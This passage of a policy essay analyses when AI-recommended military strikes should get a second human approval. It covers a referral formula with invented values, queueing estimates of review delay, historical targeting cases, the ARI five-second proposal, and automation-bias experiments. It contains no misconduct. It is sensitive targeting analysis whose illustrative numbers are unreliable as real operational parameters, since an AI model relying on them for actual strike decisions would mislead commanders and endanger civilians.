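The left side is the odds that the recommendation is wrong. The following values are invented. Suppose a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good (H = 10V), with q = 0.05 and d = 0.10. The chance of losing a sound strike is then 0.145. If the second officer catches half the errors, the right side is 0.145 ÷ 5, or 0.029, and review is worthwhile when p is above about 2.8 per cent. If the officer catches only a tenth, the right side is 0.145 and the threshold rises to about 12.7 per cent.

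The table shows the threshold for p at three levels of delay risk, with the same values of H, V and q.

| Chance that delay loses the target | Second officer catches 50% of errors | Second officer catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 2.8% | 12.7% |
| 0.50 | 9.5% | 34.4% |

When a second officer catches few errors, review is therefore justified only for riskier strikes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, that delay has a 10 per cent chance of losing the target, and that stopping one wrong strike is worth losing ten sound ones. Reviewing all 1,000 would prevent about 138 sound strikes. An officer who catches half of the errors stops 25 wrong strikes, which is worth losing 250 sound ones. An officer who catches a tenth of them stops 5, which is worth losing only 50, so the review does more harm than good. Under this rule, a command that discovers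 its second officers miss most errors should send them fewer strikes to review until they improve.

c must be based only on errors that the commander missed. In the earlier example of two officers with overlapping blind spots, c was 35 per cent, which would put the threshold at 4.0 per cent in the middle row of the table. Planted errors and experiments can supply values for c, and records of how often targets move away can supply d.

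The formula leaves out wrong strikes that review prevents only through delay, such as when a misidentified bus drives off. If wrong targets leave as often as real ones, counting these strikes would lower the 9.5 per cent threshold to about 6.5 per cent. The formula also leaves out the second officer's time, so a busy headquarters would need a higher threshold than the table gives.

### Estimating the chance of error

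A command could start by testing the software on labelled cases, where someone has already established what each object is. Testers would group the results by confidence score and count the errors in each group. The cases should come from the current theatre and include difficult ones. Analysts can label a tank in a field more easily than a half-ruined building, so a set chosen for convenience will probably make the software look more accurate than it is.

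Past strikes show how the software performed in real operations, but the outcomes are often uncertain. The rubble of a building may hold little evidence of what the building was, and a headquarters may not investigate unless someone reports civilian deaths. If the headquarters counts every unreported case as correct, its estimate of p will be too low. It also learns nothing from recommendations the commander refused unless somebody later checks those targets.

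Disagreement between the model and an analyst can be measured before a strike. If the two independently label 500 buildings and disagree about 40 of them, at least one of them is wrong each time. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 8 per cent, so at least one of them must have an error rate of 4 per cent or more. Agreement does not guarantee that a label is correct, because both may mistake a bakery for a depot.

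Unfamiliar inputs are another warning sign. Software can measure how far a new image is from the model's training images by using the model's internal representation instead of its confidence score. Lehmann and colleagues consider such signals more promising than the model's own confidence but leave open whether they would produce better-calibrated predictions. An unfamiliar image has no known error rate, but a command could still send it for review because earlier tests provide little evidence about how the model handles such images.

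All these methods need more cases than a command is likely to have at first. If testers check n randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. With 300 cases the limit is 1 per cent, because software with a 1 per cent error rate would make no errors in 300 cases about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

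For the 2.8 per cent threshold above, the rule requires about 107 cases without an error, and more if a check finds one. A force that has checked 40 cases in a new theatre and found no errors can only say that the error rate is probably below 7.5 per cent. Under the rule, it should keep referring every strike until it has more evidence. If error rates differ between, say, vehicles, homes and industrial buildings, it needs about 107 cases without an error for each.

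The figures also hold only if the checkers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide that uses the same rule, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. If the checkers find only half of the errors, the true error rate after 300 cases with no errors found could be as high as about 2 per cent, instead of 1.

### What research on deferral adds

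In machine learning, the study of when a model should hand a case to a person is called learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard design, in which one part of the system predicts a label and another part chooses between that prediction and a human expert. The best policy is to defer in each case where the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. A doubtful case should therefore stay with the model if the expert would probably do even worse.

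In this research, the expert's answer replaces the model's, whereas a second authority can only stop a strike that someone else has already approved. A force also loses some sound strikes by waiting. Comparing accuracy is therefore not enough to set a second-authority threshold, but judging the reviewer case by case is still useful. A second officer might catch 60 per cent of mislabelled buildings but only 5 per cent of clinics missing from the map. With the same invented figures as before and a 10 per cent chance of losing the target, review would be worthwhile when the probability of civilian harm is above 2.4 per cent for mislabelled buildings and above 22.5 per cent for missing clinics.

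Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged rose from about 17 per cent in the early morning to 28 per cent in the late morning. If a second officer's false blocks rose by the same amount, with a catch rate of 50 per cent and the other invented values unchanged, the threshold would rise from about 4.9 to 6.6 per cent. Nobody knows whether targeting officers' accuracy changes this much, and their catch rate could fall too.

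Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks the expert's recent record and defers less when the expert's accuracy drops. It outperformed the standard design in tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real people labelling images. The system depends on fairly prompt feedback about whether the expert was right, which a targeting cell may not get for weeks, if ever. Planted errors and shorter shifts are therefore more practical for a targeting cell.

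Review also causes more delay when more cases are waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), the system defers to an expert when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from review, including the extra delay for later cases. As the queue grows, the model has to be less reliable before the system defers a case. If a targeting cell used this rule, riskier strikes would go ahead on one approval when the headquarters is busiest, so a commander might prefer to slow the strikes down. The paper tests the method on mathematical and medical questions and assumes that the expert is always right, which would be a dangerous assumption to make about a second officer.

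Their warning about missing feedback applies more directly. Nobody checks the answers their system accepts, so an early run of good results can make a type of case look safe and end the checks that would correct that impression. Their remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. The rule of three leads to the same caution in a new theatre.

Many systems defer when the model's confidence is low. On clear images, Lehmann and colleagues found that setting aside the least confident 10 per cent of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. As artificial cloud thickened, the improvement disappeared, and for the most overconfident models, setting predictions aside lowered accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar decline in cancer detection when the images came from a different hospital system. These results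 weaken the case for rules like the one in Senator Gillibrand's bill, which would send uncertain AI outputs for additional review. Such rules may fail after a change of theatre, when the force most needs them, even if they work well in familiar conditions.

### Whether the rule puts a price on lives

The formula requires a ratio between H and V, and many people will object that nobody can measure civilian lives and military value on the same scale. If a headquarters writes "H = 10V" into a procedure, staff might also read it as permission to kill ten civilians for each target, much as they can come to treat a casualty cut-off as an allowance.

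The usual reply is that the ratio, like a casualty limit, determines who reviews a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. The rule therefore differs from attempts to calculate the legal judgment itself. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a proportionality assessment for disabling an air defence network without firing on it, where the expected harm is civilian fibre outages. The simulation assigns 0.50 to the human operator, 0.40 to the AI agent and 0.35 to environmental uncertainty. The paper concludes that the operator and agent can initially reach a lawful but fragile balance. Additional Protocol I contains no scale for determining lawfulness from such numbers.

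The reply is right about the law but doesn't fully answer the moral objection, because choosing which strikes to review affects who is killed by mistake. Still, a command that doesn't state the ratio makes the same comparison when it sets a threshold. With the invented values used earlier (q = 0.05, d = 0.10 and c = 0.5), a command that reviews strikes only when p exceeds 12.7 per cent treats a wrong strike as just twice as bad as a sound one is good. Stating the ratio at least lets someone outside the operation challenge it.

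The command often doesn't need an exact ratio of H to V. If p is 5 per cent and the other values stay the same, review is worthwhile for any H above about 5.5V, so people who put H at 10V and people who put it at 100V can agree to refer the strike. If p is 1 per cent, review is worthwhile only when H is above about 29V, so they may well disagree. A senior commander should settle those cases in advance. The procedure should state plainly that H is not a number of deaths.

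### Referring a random share

A command that can't estimate the probability of civilian harm could send a fixed share of strikes, chosen at random, to a second authority. This requires no confidence scores or value judgments, and planners can't avoid review by keeping a strike below a threshold. Officers might also check more carefully if they know that any approval may be selected, but this would need testing.

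Random selection finds far fewer errors than selection based on a good estimate of p would. If 30 out of 1,000 approved recommendations are wrong, a random 10 per cent will contain three of them on average, and a second officer who catches half of the errors reviewed will stop one or two. A good estimate might put 15 of the errors among the 100 riskiest strikes, so the same officer would stop seven or eight. A misleading estimate could do worse than chance. If an overconfident model gives its mistakes high confidence scores, the 100 strikes with the lowest scores might contain only one of the 30 errors.

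Random referral is more useful for testing the confidence scores. Because it selects cases regardless of score, it includes confident recommendations that nobody would otherwise recheck, and the results can show whether recommendations scored 0.94 are right about 94 per cent of the time in the current theatre. Random referral can also supply the clean cases needed for the rule of three. At 40 AI-recommended strikes a day, referring 10 per cent gives four cases a day, so reaching 107 would take almost four weeks even if the second officer could establish the truth each time.

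Conditions may change faster than that. *Available Guardrails* found that, within 2,000 probes, monitoring detected only 11.3 per cent of a 2.5 per cent shift in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. A command should therefore return to reviewing every strike when it knows something important has changed, such as the sensor, software version or region, instead of waiting for random checks to reveal a problem.

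Software should randomly select strikes for review only after the commander has recorded a decision, so that the commander can't count on a second check when deciding. This applies whether the command samples all strikes or only those below a threshold. The software should also keep the result if planners withdraw a strike and resubmit it, because otherwise they could keep resubmitting it until it escaped review. Some selected strikes will be too urgent to wait. The command should record each exemption and examine the target afterwards, because leaving urgent strikes out of the sample would hide the errors that people make under the most time pressure.

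## How much time a second approval takes and what the delay costs

How often a command loses a target while waiting for a second check depends on how long the check takes. The check has four parts: staff assemble a file for the second officer, someone reaches that officer, the file waits behind other files, and the officer reads it and decides. A command that wants to save time has to know which part is slow. Adding reviewers, for example, would shorten the wait behind other files but not the time staff take to assemble each one.

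### Published timings

Most published timings cover the whole process and don't separate these parts. *From Sensor to Shooter* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) reports one of the fastest, from Afghanistan in 2001. A forward air controller on the ground measured the position of Taliban troops and tanks on a ridge, and a B-52 struck them within 19 minutes. The controller could see the target clearly and already had authority to release strikes on tanks in that area. A 15-minute review by a second officer would have added almost 80 per cent to the time. General John Jumper, then the Air Force chief of staff, wanted no more than ten minutes between a sensor's first sighting and an aircraft locking on.

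Approval of planned targets has sometimes taken weeks. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, representatives of more than a dozen countries voted on what to bomb, and fixed targets took 14 days on average to approve. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, says planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take over 45 days. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he blames a rule that some targets required complete certainty of no collateral damage. The Kosovo delay seems to have come mainly from the number of approvers and the Syrian one from the standard of proof, so the two figures are of little use for estimating how much time one additional officer would add.

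Figures for the separate parts are almost entirely missing:

- For assembling the file, the nearest figure is the 97 per cent cut in the time that Army staff needed to validate civilian information in an exercise. Without the original time, nobody can convert that into minutes. An Air Force squadron tested an AI tool for dynamic targeting teams in June 2025, but the magazine's account gives no timings.
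- For reaching the officer, there seems to be no public figure at all. Peter Gersten's story of waking General Austin shows that the officer may be asleep, but he doesn't say how long the call took.
- For waiting in the queue, no measurements appear to be public either, though a calculation can give a rough idea.
- For reading and deciding, the disputed reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza concern the first approver, not a second one.

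### A queue at the tempo of the Iran campaign

The Pentagon's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours for the Iran campaign comes from a sworn declaration by its AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the document is authentic. The government used the figure in court to defend the power supply of xAI's data centres (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security*, 2026), so it had a reason to stress the software's productivity. The figure is still the best public one for a short, intense period.

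The strikes averaged 20.8 an hour over 96 hours. If every strike needed a second approval and each review took an assumed average of 15 minutes, an average of 5.2 reviewers would be busy at any time (20.8 × 0.25). Five reviewers could finish only 20 reviews an hour, so about 80 strikes would be waiting after 96 hours. Six could keep up over the whole period, but strikes would still queue whenever several arrived together.

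The standard way to estimate the wait is a queueing model called M/M/c, where c is the number of reviewers. It assumes that files arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that the next free reviewer takes the file that has waited longest. Let λ be the number of files arriving per hour, μ the number that one reviewer finishes per hour, and a the ratio λ/μ, here 5.2. The probability that a new file has to wait is:

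P(wait) = B / (a⁰/0! + a¹/1! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The mean wait across all files, including those that don't wait, is P(wait)/(cμ − λ), where c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of files each reviewer can handle per hour, and λ is the number of files that arrive per hour. With six reviewers, 66 per cent of files wait, and the mean is 0.66 ÷ (24 − 20.8) hours, or about 12 minutes.

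| Strikes referred | Reviewers on duty | Mean wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| All (20.8 an hour) | 5 | Keeps growing |
| All | 6 | 13 minutes |
| All | 7 | 3 minutes |
| All | 8 | 1 minute |
| One in ten (2.1 an hour) | 1 | 16 minutes |
| One in ten | 2 | 1 minute |

Two extra reviewers cut the wait from 13 minutes to one, even though the work keeps only 5.2 people busy on average. To keep waits short, a command therefore has to staff the desk above the average workload and accept that some reviewers will often be idle.

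If the threshold sends only one strike in ten to a second officer, reviews take up about half of one person's time. With only one reviewer, however, files that arrive during a review have to wait, and the mean wait is longer than when six reviewers handle every strike. Adding a second reviewer cuts the mean wait to a minute. In each case, reading the file then takes the officer another 15 minutes.

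The number of reviewers needed varies greatly with the pace of strikes. Stanley told a conference that US forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported. That is about 14 an hour, enough to occupy 3.6 reviewers at any moment. War on the Rocks uses a widely cited peak of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, which would occupy 10.4 reviewers. Its figure of about 86 seconds per decision assumes that one officer makes every decision in turn. Ten officers sharing the work would have over 14 minutes for each one. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, and reviewing 10,000 a day would occupy 104 people.

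The estimate may be too low because it is based on targets struck rather than strikes approved. A second officer would also review approved strikes that were never carried out, for example because the target moved. If there were two approvals for every target struck, the workload would double to the equivalent of 10.4 reviewers. Air strikes also tend to come in waves, so waits would be longer than if requests arrived at random.

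In the model, however, every file arrives just before the strike. The 13,000 targets included 1,450 in Iran's industrial base, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Factories don't move, so a second officer could have reviewed those files days or weeks earlier. The hourly queue matters most for targets that a force finds during the campaign, and the number of those targets isn't public.

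### What delay can cost

The most obvious risk of delay is that the target leaves. Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for an hour on average and is equally likely to move at any moment. The chance that it has gone after t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/60). With eight reviewers, the whole check takes about 16 minutes and the chance is 23 per cent. With six, it takes about 28 minutes and the chance is 37 per cent. Under the referral formula, with a catch rate of 50 per cent and the other invented values unchanged, cutting the desk from eight reviewers to six raises the threshold for review from about 5.2 to 7.5 per cent, so fewer strikes are worth reviewing.

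During a delay, a force can also lose the aircraft it would use for the strike. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a US special forces team was tracking three vehicles it believed were carrying insurgents. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the crew of an AC-130 gunship warned at 05:31 that they had fuel for about five more minutes. The ground commander decided that the vehicles were still too far away, and the gunship left at 05:34. The gunship's commander later said the crew knew the team would be in greater danger without them.

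Collateral damage estimates also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called them "perishable" in 2009. In the earlier example, the estimate for the warehouse was "low" only for an attack by day. If the second officer receives the file 20 minutes before dark and takes 30 minutes to approve the strike, the approval comes 10 minutes after dark, when the estimate no longer applies. An approval should therefore have an expiry time, after which someone has to confirm the estimate again.

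### The missed chance to kill Mullah Omar

People who argue against extra approvals often point to the missed chance to kill Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. Deptula, who was in the air command centre in Saudi Arabia that night, says that early in the war every bomb dropped in Afghanistan needed approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command. He blames the restrictive rules of engagement for the missed chance and asks how many people died because of it.

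The Independent reported that, within about a week, the journalist Seymour Hersh had also blamed the chain of command, writing in The New Yorker that bureaucracy had let Omar escape. Dawn's *US missed chance to kill Omar* (2001) reports that Hersh also said the exact sequence of events was unclear.

Later accounts make the case look less like a delay. Richard Whittle's history, which Strategic Study India (2014) reposted, describes a Predator drone circling Omar's compound for two hours while planners decided against bombing because they feared killing innocent people. Omar's group then drove away, and the drone followed. Deptula told Public Radio Tulsa (2016) that the group later entered small adobe huts, and that commanders rejected a 1,000-pound bomb because it might kill innocent people. They chose the drone's much smaller missile instead, but the CIA took control of the drone and fired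 before they expected.

Writers also disagree about what that missile was for. Duray (2019), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, describes it as an attempt to "flush out" Omar for a later attack. The Atlantic's *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* calls it a botched attack in which the United States lost a likely chance to kill him. According to The Intercept's (2015) summary of research by the journalist Chris Woods, orders from the CIA, the Air Force, Central Command and the White House conflicted, and nobody was quite sure who ordered the shot.

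If the later accounts are right, Omar escaped because commanders with two hours to decide judged the risk to civilians too high, and the organisations involved then got in each other's way, not because a strike was waiting for approval. Central approval may still have contributed, because an air commander with the authority to bomb might have decided differently. The case is better evidence of the harm that a refusal or unclear authority can do than of the harm from a 15-minute review. A second-authority rule that applied to the Air Force but not to the CIA would have left the same confusion over authority that night.

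Press reports about the same war also said that slow approvals might have let some Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders escape, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted early in 2002. The *Journal of Military Ethics* published Thomas Ricks's *Target Approval Delays Cost Air Force Key Hits* (2002) along with responses. There seems to be no public count of the targets that US forces lost to late approvals, or of how many of those targets were what the crews believed them to be. Without one, neither critics nor supporters of extra approvals can show how common the losses were.

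### What waiting can gain

Civilians may leave or arrive during a delay, so waiting protects them only if someone keeps watching and can choose the moment of attack. If a bus is unloading across the road from the warehouse, a force that watches by drone for 15 minutes can strike after the passengers have gone. If nobody is watching while the file sits in a queue for those 15 minutes, the risk to civilians could just as easily rise as fall.

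New evidence usually helps more than rereading the commander's file, so a second officer with 15 minutes should probably request a new image first and read the file while waiting for it.

The Uruzgan case shows how quickly evidence can change. Two minutes after the gunship left, analysts watching the drone video reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, according to Geographical Imaginations. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) reports that US forces later attacked anyway and killed as many as 23 civilians. Waiting gave the analysts time to raise a warning, which helps only if it reaches someone willing and able to stop the strike.

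In another case from 2010, holding fire seems to have worked. Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions as it entered a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from. He and his wingman decided not to, because 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed the surrounding buildings. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions. Cantwell says no vehicles exploded and nobody was killed in the meantime. If the enemy's fire had been more accurate, soldiers could have died during those 15 minutes.

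### Exemptions for urgent strikes and self-defence

In the 2009 instruction, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the collateral damage method must not be the sole reason for delaying "time-sensitive targeting". They also said the method doesn't limit a commander's right of self-defence, but force used in self-defence should not exceed what a decisive response requires.

The first of these provisions doesn't rule out a second authority. It concerns delay caused only by the estimate, and a second officer may have other reasons to wait, such as doubt about the target's identity. The rules of engagement could also require two approvals. But a rule triggered only by the CDE level would fit badly with this guidance, because the estimate would be the only reason for the delay. Adding other triggers, such as old imagery or doubt about the target's function, would largely avoid the conflict.

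Troops under fire need an exemption from second approval, but it is harder to say how long before an expected attack the exemption should begin. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* reports that the rules for the US counter-terrorism mission in Afghanistan allowed "anticipatory self-defense", and that the ground commander in Uruzgan called in the strike on that basis. Yet earlier that morning he had judged the vehicles too far away to attack and let the gunship go. A second officer could have reviewed the video between that decision and the strike.

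A command could limit the exemption to troops who are under fire or expect an attack before a reviewer could answer. If the enemy is 40 minutes away and a review takes 16 minutes, there is time for one. The commander could still strike without the second officer's approval if the situation suddenly worsened.

### Ways to shorten the delay

For a fixed target, the second officer can review the file during planning, days before the attack, and then check only what has changed since on the day. Palantir has shown a tool that could help, called the Collateral Concern Check. It searches the area around a target for schools, hospitals, homes and similar sites, and always uses the no-strike list. Commanders choose the radius and the other data, and can require several checks during the process.

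Early review works less well in wars where most targets appear at short notice. *An Air War Like No Other* (Grant 2002) reports that US aircrews in Afghanistan in 2001 received their targets after take-off 80 per cent of the time. The second officer could still study the area in advance and learn where the clinics and markets are, leaving less to read when a target appeared.

A command can also clear a class of targets in advance, such as tanks in a particular valley. The controller who directed the 19-minute strike had this kind of permission. It removes nearly all the delay, but makes the strike depend on identifying the target correctly. If software mistakes a lorry for a tank, the lorry counts as cleared and nobody checks it again. The permission should therefore apply only when a person has identified the target on live video or by eye.

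Clearing a whole area for attack also requires the command to know who is in it. After about ten days of bombing in 2001, US commanders divided Afghanistan into engagement zones. According to Benjamin Lambeth's *Air Power Against Terror*, a 2005 study for RAND, aircrews still couldn't attack everything that moved in these zones without Central Command's prior approval, because it was uncertain where friendly Afghan fighters and allied special forces were.

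Putting a second officer on shift in the operations room removes most of the time needed to reach one, but it takes many people. Keeping eight reviewers on duty around the clock takes at least 16 officers working twelve-hour shifts, before allowing for illness or leave. In 2001 Saudi Arabia limited the number of US military personnel at the command centre, and Lambeth reports that staff worked 14 to 19 hours a day for 60 days without time off. Fewer than 40 per cent of the new arrivals had been trained in the centre's procedures. Second officers drawn from a staff like that would have been as tired as the people they were checking.

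A time limit is the cheapest remedy because it needs no extra staff. It guarantees that a strike won't wait for hours, but its value depends on what happens to a strike that nobody reviews in time.

### What happens when the time runs out

Suppose a strike can wait up to 15 minutes for a reviewer. If no review has begun by then, the strike leaves the queue. Under a strike default, it then goes ahead on the commander's approval alone, and under a hold default, it stops. With eight reviewers at the 96-hour tempo, only about 9 of 2,000 strikes would leave the queue unreviewed under the same queueing assumptions, so the choice of default hardly matters. With six reviewers, about 108 would.

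The default matters far more on a day with 1,000 strikes. Eight reviewers can finish only 32 an hour while almost 42 arrive, so about 240 strikes would run out of time. The table is based on three assumptions: 30 of the 1,000 approved strikes are wrong, reviewers catch half of the wrong strikes they see, and they block 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| Default | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Sound strikes blocked or held |
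|---|---|---|
| Strike | 19 | 37 |
| Hold | 11 | 270 |

With a strike default, the second check is weakest on the busiest days, when the first approver is also likely to be most rushed. This default also gives an impatient commander a reason to understaff the review desk or send files late, because more strikes will then go ahead unreviewed. A hold default gives the commander a reason to provide enough reviewers and send files early.

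In this example, holding stops 7 more wrong strikes but also holds back 233 more sound ones. If all the targets of those sound strikes escape, holding does more harm than good, even for a command that considers a wrong strike ten times as bad as a sound one is good. If most of the targets are buildings that the force can attack the next day, holding may be worthwhile, provided someone reviews the held strikes before they go ahead.

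A command could therefore hold strikes on fixed targets but, when time runs out on a moving one, send the file to a named senior officer outside the operation, who must consent or refuse. The officer would have little time, but a person would have made the decision, and investigators would know who it was. If no such officer is available, the strike should be held unless the self-defence exemption applies. Otherwise, a moving target would need only one approval whenever the headquarters was busy.

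### The five-second proposal

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for human decisions between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and an autonomous weapon's attack. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The proposal exempts defensive systems that cannot wait, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds.

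The number comes mostly from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't build even a minimal understanding of the situation. More time improves their understanding, but by less and less after about seven seconds. ARI calls this a close civilian parallel and acknowledges that research on the military problem is limited.

The comparison with drivers works well for an operator who has to notice an obvious error, such as a friendly aircraft on the screen. It works poorly for an officer judging a warehouse, who has to open a file and compare images, whereas a driver can already see the road. ARI's evidence for an upper limit is weaker still. It cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify friendly forces. This shows that old data are harmful, but it doesn't show that giving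 a person ten seconds to think is harmful when the data stay current.

ARI also cites the Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. It admits that a five-second minimum wouldn't have solved that problem, and calls the minimum a precondition for judgment, "not a guarantee" of meaningful oversight. Services could require more time where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

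The proposed five-second minimum adds little risk of losing a target. The launcher that stays for an hour on average has only about a 0.14 per cent chance of leaving in that time. ARI accepts that a delay could still matter against an enemy whose weapons attack at machine speed. The benefit is also small for the strikes that a second authority would review, because the approvals reported in Gaza took about four times as long as the minimum, and five seconds isn't enough to reach another officer, let alone obtain a new image.

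ARI also doesn't say what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. It wants the rule to make semi-autonomous operation the normal case, which implies that the weapon waits for approval. But it also describes the window as preserving "some possibility of intervention", which could mean that the weapon fires unless someone stops it. In that case, an operator who needs six seconds to spot the mistake is too late. If the weapon waits, the operator can take longer, and the five-second minimum only prevents them from approving too quickly.

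## Experiments on whether people catch automation errors, alone and in pairs

More time helps an officer only if the officer uses it to look for mistakes. The earlier calculations assumed that a second officer catches either half or a tenth of the errors the commander misses, and both figures were invented. Psychologists have measured how often people catch automation errors, mostly with students who watch simulated control panels or search images for faults. These tasks are very different from targeting, but they show how readily people accept wrong advice from a machine and how much a second person improves error detection.

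### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The most relevant military experiment tested people one at a time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025, after the director of their compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit. The public answers came from a 2022 survey. To make the groups similar, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

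Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. Each recommendation was randomly set to be right or wrong, so about half were wrong.

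Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, including rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets (margin of error about 4 percentage points) and 18.2 per cent for the public (about 3 points), after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

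Some of the public's switching may have been sensible, because someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, about what guessing between two answers would achieve, while cadets identified 77 per cent. Practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

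The finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds is probably misleading. Such a rate would be a serious problem for a force with good software, but it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected the advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, nearly all of them.

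If so, the 8.3 per cent figure understates how often wrong advice changes a right answer, because its denominator includes cases where the cadet was already wrong. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were in practice, wrong advice changed about 11 per cent of the right answers.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice, right or wrong. Its tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about two fifths less often than the public.

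Cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers, but they did respond to how the survey described an adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-placed trust, which it would be in real life if the tests were good, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. A reassuring label on a targeting screen could likewise make officers more willing to accept a bad recommendation if the system was tested in a different theatre.

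### What experience with AI seems to change

The public answers came from an earlier experiment with the same task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz, questions about familiarity, and experience with programming and AI applications.

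People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with a modest background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve covers switches after both right and wrong advice, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes. Someone who accepted only the correct recommendations would switch more often than someone who ignored them all. Horowitz and Kahn also report that, among people who did badly during practice, those with more AI background made better use of AI advice. The share of their switches that were for the better rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

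The cadets had a higher average AI background score than the matched public, 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this puts cadets past the peak of the curve. That is plausible, but they weighted the parts of the score differently from the earlier study, so the cadets' average can't be placed directly on the older curve. More importantly, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in the 2026 analysis, whereas being a cadet did, lowering the odds by about 60 per cent.

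The cadets' advantage could therefore come from military training, from West Point's selection of students, or from greater effort on a task that resembles their future work. Public familiarity with AI also grew between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that this growth matters little because the aircraft task requires no technical knowledge, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. The results are encouraging about future officers, but a command shouldn't assume that a course on AI would halve its officers' errors.

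### Errors that the machine doesn't flag

The aircraft experiments tested only errors of commission. They couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to correct their answer.

Older flight-simulator research covers both kinds of error. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 student volunteers used a basic simulator. Half had an automated aid, and half relied on the instruments alone. The students with the aid did far worse on the events used to test for automation bias.

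*Automation*, a report on this line of research, compares responses to the same events with and without an aid and concludes that the aid created the omission errors. People who had no aid kept watching the instruments. But on events where the aid didn't fail, people who had it responded correctly 88.67 per cent of the time, against 83.68 per cent for those without it.

Removing the software would therefore also have a drawback, since people would respond correctly to about 50 fewer of every 1,000 ordinary events. But average accuracy is a poor measure of safety if the errors people still make with the software are concentrated in the most dangerous cases, such as civilian sites that opened after the last map update.

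### Two people monitoring the same machine

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, then tested whether a second person would help by comparing people working alone with two-person crews in which both members monitored the same system. They found that crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to flag, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them.

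The experiments didn't measure how carefully each person monitored the system. The two-person crews might have done no better than people working alone because each member relaxed, or because both looked carefully and trusted the same wrong display. A command would need to know which, since the first problem calls for better incentives and the second for different evidence.

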